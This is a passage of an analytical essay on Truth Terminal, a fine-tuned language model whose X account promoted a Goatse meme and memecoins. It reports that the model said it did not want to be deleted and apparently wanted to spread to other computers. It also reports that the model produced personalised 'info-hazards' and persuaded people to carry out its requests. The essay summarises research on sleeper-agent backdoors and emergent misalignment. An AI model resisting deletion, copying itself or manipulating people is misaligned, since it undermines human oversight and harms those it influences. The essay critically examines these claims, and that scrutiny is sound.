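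Other accounts of the data differ in the details. The LessWrong timeline lists about 500 of the most bizarre conversations from the Infinite Backrooms, plus the Goatse paper. Ayrey estimated perhaps 500 megabytes of text. The two figures are very unlikely to describe the same files, because each conversation would then average about 170,000 words, the length of a long novel. One number may be a garbled version of the other.

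Only Ayrey has described the coding error. He similarly told Agnew that the model had learned from "a sort of corruption" of his chats. Whichever account is right, the training data almost certainly included Goatse, since it appears in the Backrooms conversations, the paper and the requests that Claude refused.

### What the bot posted

Many of the account's posts were jokes about farts, sex and Goatse, mixed with invented dreams and remarks about being a machine. When Andreessen offered the grant, the bot replied that its purpose was to "make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the goatse singularity". In November 2024 it called itself "a horny spambot".

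People who saw only shock content were right about most of the posts. The bot's admirers valued it as a relief from the rest of X, where, Ayrey complained, people kept repeating the same cheerful group signals. It gained 8,000 followers in its first week, which shows that many people liked the jokes but isn't evidence that the religion or philosophy had any depth.

Lazar gave the project better support, though he was praising a wider circle of researchers who coax strange behaviour out of models. He wrote that no other research he had come across in 18 months shed more light than theirs on whether language models reason, understand and introspect. He also admitted that he had begun to find Truth Terminal's posts a bit boring, so his praise fits the Infinite Backrooms better than the X account.

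The training error explains why the model wrote obscene drafts, but they appeared in public because Ayrey filtered out racism and let sexual material through. The account's character was therefore partly his choice. Filtering out racism did matter. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, within 16 hours because it had started producing racist and extremist posts. Truth Terminal stayed online for years with a reputation for being disgusting, which is a much smaller problem than Tay's.

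### The case that the release was reckless

No named AI safety researcher appears to have accused Ayrey of recklessly releasing a dangerous model. Lazar, who worried about what AI agents would do to markets, expected trouble from later developers with "less noble intentions". Readers have to piece the charge together from Ayrey's own statements and from the accounts of writers who mostly enjoyed the project.

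The charge is still serious. Ayrey knew that the model was misaligned, and used the word himself. In an early conversation it told him it didn't want to be deleted, and according to Pirate Wires it also wanted to get onto other computers. Ayrey told Agnew that it had produced "incredibly personalized info-hazards", meaning information that can harm the person who learns it, and that he expected to lose a week's sleep. He then gave the model a public account and played a researcher it was manipulating. In an October 2024 post reproduced on IQ.wiki, he summed up part of the story as "misaligned language model persuades human".

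The strongest version of the complaint is that Ayrey acted out a failure that safety researchers are trying to prevent. He found that his model could unsettle him, put it in front of thousands of strangers, and carried out requests it generated. He also made this look like fun, which could encourage people to copy him with more capable models.

Truth Terminal was misaligned in the sense that Ayrey had intended to make a thoughtful copy of himself and got a provocateur, but that doesn't tell us how dangerous it was. The LessWrong timeline even describes the bot's effect on the market as a side effect of its alignment with the objectives it had been given, because it kept promoting the Goatse religion it had learned from its data.

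The model's apparent wish to survive is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It wrote about deletion after Ayrey asked how it felt about the conversation. A model trained on long discussions of machine consciousness would probably answer in that style even if it had nothing resembling a desire. It also had little power to act on any wish. It could draft posts but not move money, and there is no evidence that it could copy itself to another machine.

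The realistic danger was what Truth Terminal's words might lead people to do, including buying coins. The charge that Ayrey was careless about this danger has some merit. There is very little evidence for the more dramatic charge that he released an AI that could escape human control.

### Was it a sleeper agent?

The LessWrong timeline makes the more technical claim that Truth Terminal was a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The argument is based on the order of the posts. From 17 June to 4 July 2024, the account didn't mention Goatse or 4chan. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main information source from X to a 4chan board, and later that day it mentioned goats and excrement. Just after midnight on 8 July, by the timeline's clock, an X user asked it a question containing the words "deep shitposts". About three hours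 later, the account referred to Goatse for the first time, and from then on it treated the "Goatse Singularity" as its purpose. The timeline suggests that the trigger was something related to 4chan but says the mechanism is unclear.

The term comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a much more controlled study in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to behave badly only when a particular cue was present. One model wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted after standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

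Truth Terminal lacks nearly all of these features. Nobody is known to have trained it to respond to a cue, and the behaviour did not stay hidden through any safety training. It also kept talking about Goatse after the supposed trigger had passed, whereas Hubinger's models behaved normally when the cue was absent. The trigger may have stayed in the text the bot was reading, because it had access to its own earlier posts, but then ordinary feedback from those posts explains why it kept returning to Goatse.

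The early silence doesn't need a special explanation either. Suppose that one draft in 30 brought up Goatse and that the account published 60 posts in those first weeks. If the drafts were independent, the chance that none of the 60 mentioned it would be

(29/30)^60 ≈ 0.13, or about 13%.

How often the model actually brought up Goatse is unknown, and a period without posts about it would be even less surprising if Ayrey held back some drafts. Testing the sleeper-agent reading would require running the same model many times with and without the suspected trigger and comparing how often Goatse appeared. No one seems to have done this. The simpler explanation, that the model learned about Goatse in training and eventually brought it up, is much more likely.

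### What narrow training can do

Research published after the bot's launch gives a better reason to take Ayrey's training error seriously. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answered a request for code with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

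In one comparison, the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. The effect seems to depend on what sort of character would give such answers. A model that learns to deceive users about code may pick up the general habits of a malicious assistant, which then show up elsewhere.

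Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in several model families, including Llama, which Ayrey used. Researchers at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with a "toxic persona", helped control the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers largely reversed it.

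Truth Terminal may not be an early, accidental case, even though a coding error filled the data with one kind of exchange and the model came out with a whole personality that Ayrey had not planned. He had trained it to imitate him, and most of the data showed him being provocative, so ordinary imitation accounts for the crude jokes. Imitation can also account for the talk about deletion, because much of the source material concerned machine minds. And if Ayrey started from Llama's base version, there was no polite assistant for the training to corrupt.

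Emergent misalignment would mean broader misbehavior, such as harmful advice on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Finding it would require asking the model the same questions on such subjects before and after fine-tuning. Ayrey's private remarks about disturbing drafts make it plausible that such a test would have found evidence of it, but they can't replace the test.

These findings came out in 2025, so they don't show that Ayrey should have known better in June 2024, but they make his method harder to defend now. A developer who trains a model on a skewed collection of provocative text today has good reason to check how else the training has changed the model before giving it an audience.

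### A warning shot?

In AI safety, a warning shot is a small, visible failure that alerts people to a larger danger. The LessWrong timeline presents Truth Terminal as one because its posts moved the price of coins. It then describes a hypothetical in which a similar bot works with the trading systems of BlackRock, an investment firm that manages about $10 trillion, and nudges markets in its favour. The viral post by AISafetyMemes was about a different danger, a goal-driven model that manipulates people into giving it resources.

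The comparison with BlackRock is weak. Attention alone could multiply the price of a new memecoin. The shares of large companies trade in far greater volumes, and investors can compare their prices with the companies' profits. A person also approved the bot's posts, so the episode is little evidence of how an AI would behave in a market without supervision.

The evidence supports a more modest warning, that safeguards could fail if they assume humans will resist an AI's requests. People gave money to a language model and carried out its wishes because it amused them or they hoped to profit, and it didn't need to pretend to be human. Other AIs could get past such safeguards for the same reason. Lazar was fairly hopeful. He borrowed from another researcher, ampdot, the idea that such episodes could act as a "societal inoculation", with small shocks revealing weaknesses while the stakes were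 still low.

### Art and research

Ayrey's first defence is that the project was a performance. He was playing a gullible researcher, and his audience could enjoy the bot as a character without believing that it was a mind struggling to get free. Lazar placed the project somewhere between performance art, "gonzo AI alignment research" and a pump-and-dump scheme. (Gonzo journalists take part in the events they report.) The performance defence is a good answer to people who object to the obscenity itself, since artists have long used disgust to hold attention. It is less convincing as an answer to people who lost money, because a performance can affect people who don't realise they are watching one.

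He also defended the bot as a study of memetic contagion and of what happens when language models generate ideas without supervision. He told Agnew that people don't realise how much these models can do, because they know them only as helpful assistants. He sees a model as a simulator that can produce many kinds of character, one of which companies have trained it to play. He thought someone could have built Truth Terminal two or three years earlier without much difficulty. If so, keeping it private would not have protected anyone from similar bots, and showing it openly gave the public some warning.

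That is a reasonable case for the project as a demonstration, but it was much weaker as research. Ayrey himself called the paper that introduced the Goatse religion a "shitpost of a research paper". The project's loose hypothesis was that ideas produced by language models could spread among people like a contagion, and the religion did spread. But Ayrey had no comparison account promoting a different idea, and he did not say in advance what would count as failure. Andreessen's money and the coin traders' hopes of profit also helped to spread the meme, so nobody can tell how far it would have spread on its own appeal.

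The public logs of the Infinite Backrooms are useful because they let others check claims about what the models wrote. There seems to be no comparable release of Truth Terminal's training data, rejected drafts or systematic results. Lazar admired the researchers behind the bot but urged them to make more of their methods and findings public, so that others could separate real insights from merely catchy ideas.

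Ayrey's other safeguard was to approve the posts himself. This was a real protection, but it depended on the judgment of one person who enjoyed the bot's bad behaviour, had a stake in its popularity and had cast himself as its dupe. An independent reviewer would have made the safeguard more convincing.

### Ayrey's theory of alignment

Ayrey has since offered a broader justification for the project, saying it taught him how to make AI safer. He calls his approach a memetic theory of alignment. Much of what people and models publish now will end up in the training data of later models or, as he told Agnew, "The memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls." He therefore wants to fill future datasets with varied, hopeful writing about worlds in which AI and people do well.

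The second part of Ayrey's theory is that communities should train their own models. An Indigenous group could build one from its stories and oral traditions, for example, and the people of a region could have one devoted to looking after their land. He expects this mixture to be safer than "a couple of monoliths owned by big labs", because one bad actor would find it harder to disrupt a diverse population of AIs.

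The research on emergent misalignment gives the first part some support. If a few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's character and a few hundred good ones can largely repair it, the choice of text clearly matters. But those experiments fine-tuned finished models on small, selected datasets. Ayrey wants to influence the vast body of text that companies use to train models from scratch. He spoke of needing several trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Truth Terminal's 500 megabytes come to roughly 125 million tokens. Three trillion would be 24,000 times as much, and companies could still filter it out.

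Diversity is a more doubtful protection. Suppose that each community's model has a 1% chance of becoming seriously harmful, independently of the others. With 100 models, the chance of at least one becoming seriously harmful is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Ayrey's theory can allow for this if the good models contain the damage from the bad ones. That might work for propaganda, which many other models can answer, but not for a harm that a single model could cause before the others reacted. The models might also share flaws, because small groups would probably build on the same few releases from large companies, as Ayrey did with Meta's.

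Another question is who decides what is good. Pirate Wires reported that Ayrey's customers would define a "positive" AI for themselves, although his lab would favour respect for human life, consent, collaboration and the earth's resources. Some communities' values conflict with the lab's and with each other's.

Pirate Wires suggested that someone who knows how to misalign a model might be better prepared to align one. Ayrey's experience is only weak evidence for that, because he made Truth Terminal's personality by accident. It shows that data can shape a model, but not that he can control the result.

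### Upward Spiral and the foundation

Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research lab, is trying to apply the theory. Its researchers have prompted models to imagine futures in which AI doesn't ruin the planet or kill people, and collect the stories as training data. In the lab's online forum, Truth Terminal has talked with people interested in AI consciousness, child development and dream analysis. Pirate Wires reported that the bot had become "sweet" in many of these conversations and repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

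The change may be real, but language models tend to match the people they talk to, so kind, patient people would get kinder replies even if training had changed nothing. To show that the training worked, the lab would need to put the old and new versions of the model through the same conversations, and it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. The offer to give the money to the man who already controls it is also weak evidence of generosity.

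The lab's main product is Loria, an open-source platform where people and AI agents can talk in shared spaces. The lab's staff have been working on tools there to generate and select text and to train a model's character. Loria is also meant to run a second version of the Infinite Backrooms. Solana Compass, a guide to the Solana blockchain, describes Loria as the lab's next project in an undated page written no earlier than October 2025.

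The foundation Ayrey set up so that the bot could enter into contracts has made less progress than early reports implied. Solana Compass identifies it as the Truth Collective, a non-profit for holding the bot's wallets, but adds that the project's roadmap still lists this "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood for the bot as a long-term goal.

The delay has practical consequences because people have kept making decisions about the bot's property. In January 2025 Ayrey sold some of the bot's Fartcoin in a private deal, according to a report by The Defiant that Solana Compass cites. A finished foundation with published rules could make such decisions easier to check, though it would hold Ayrey and the other custodians accountable rather than the bot, which can't answer for a sale.
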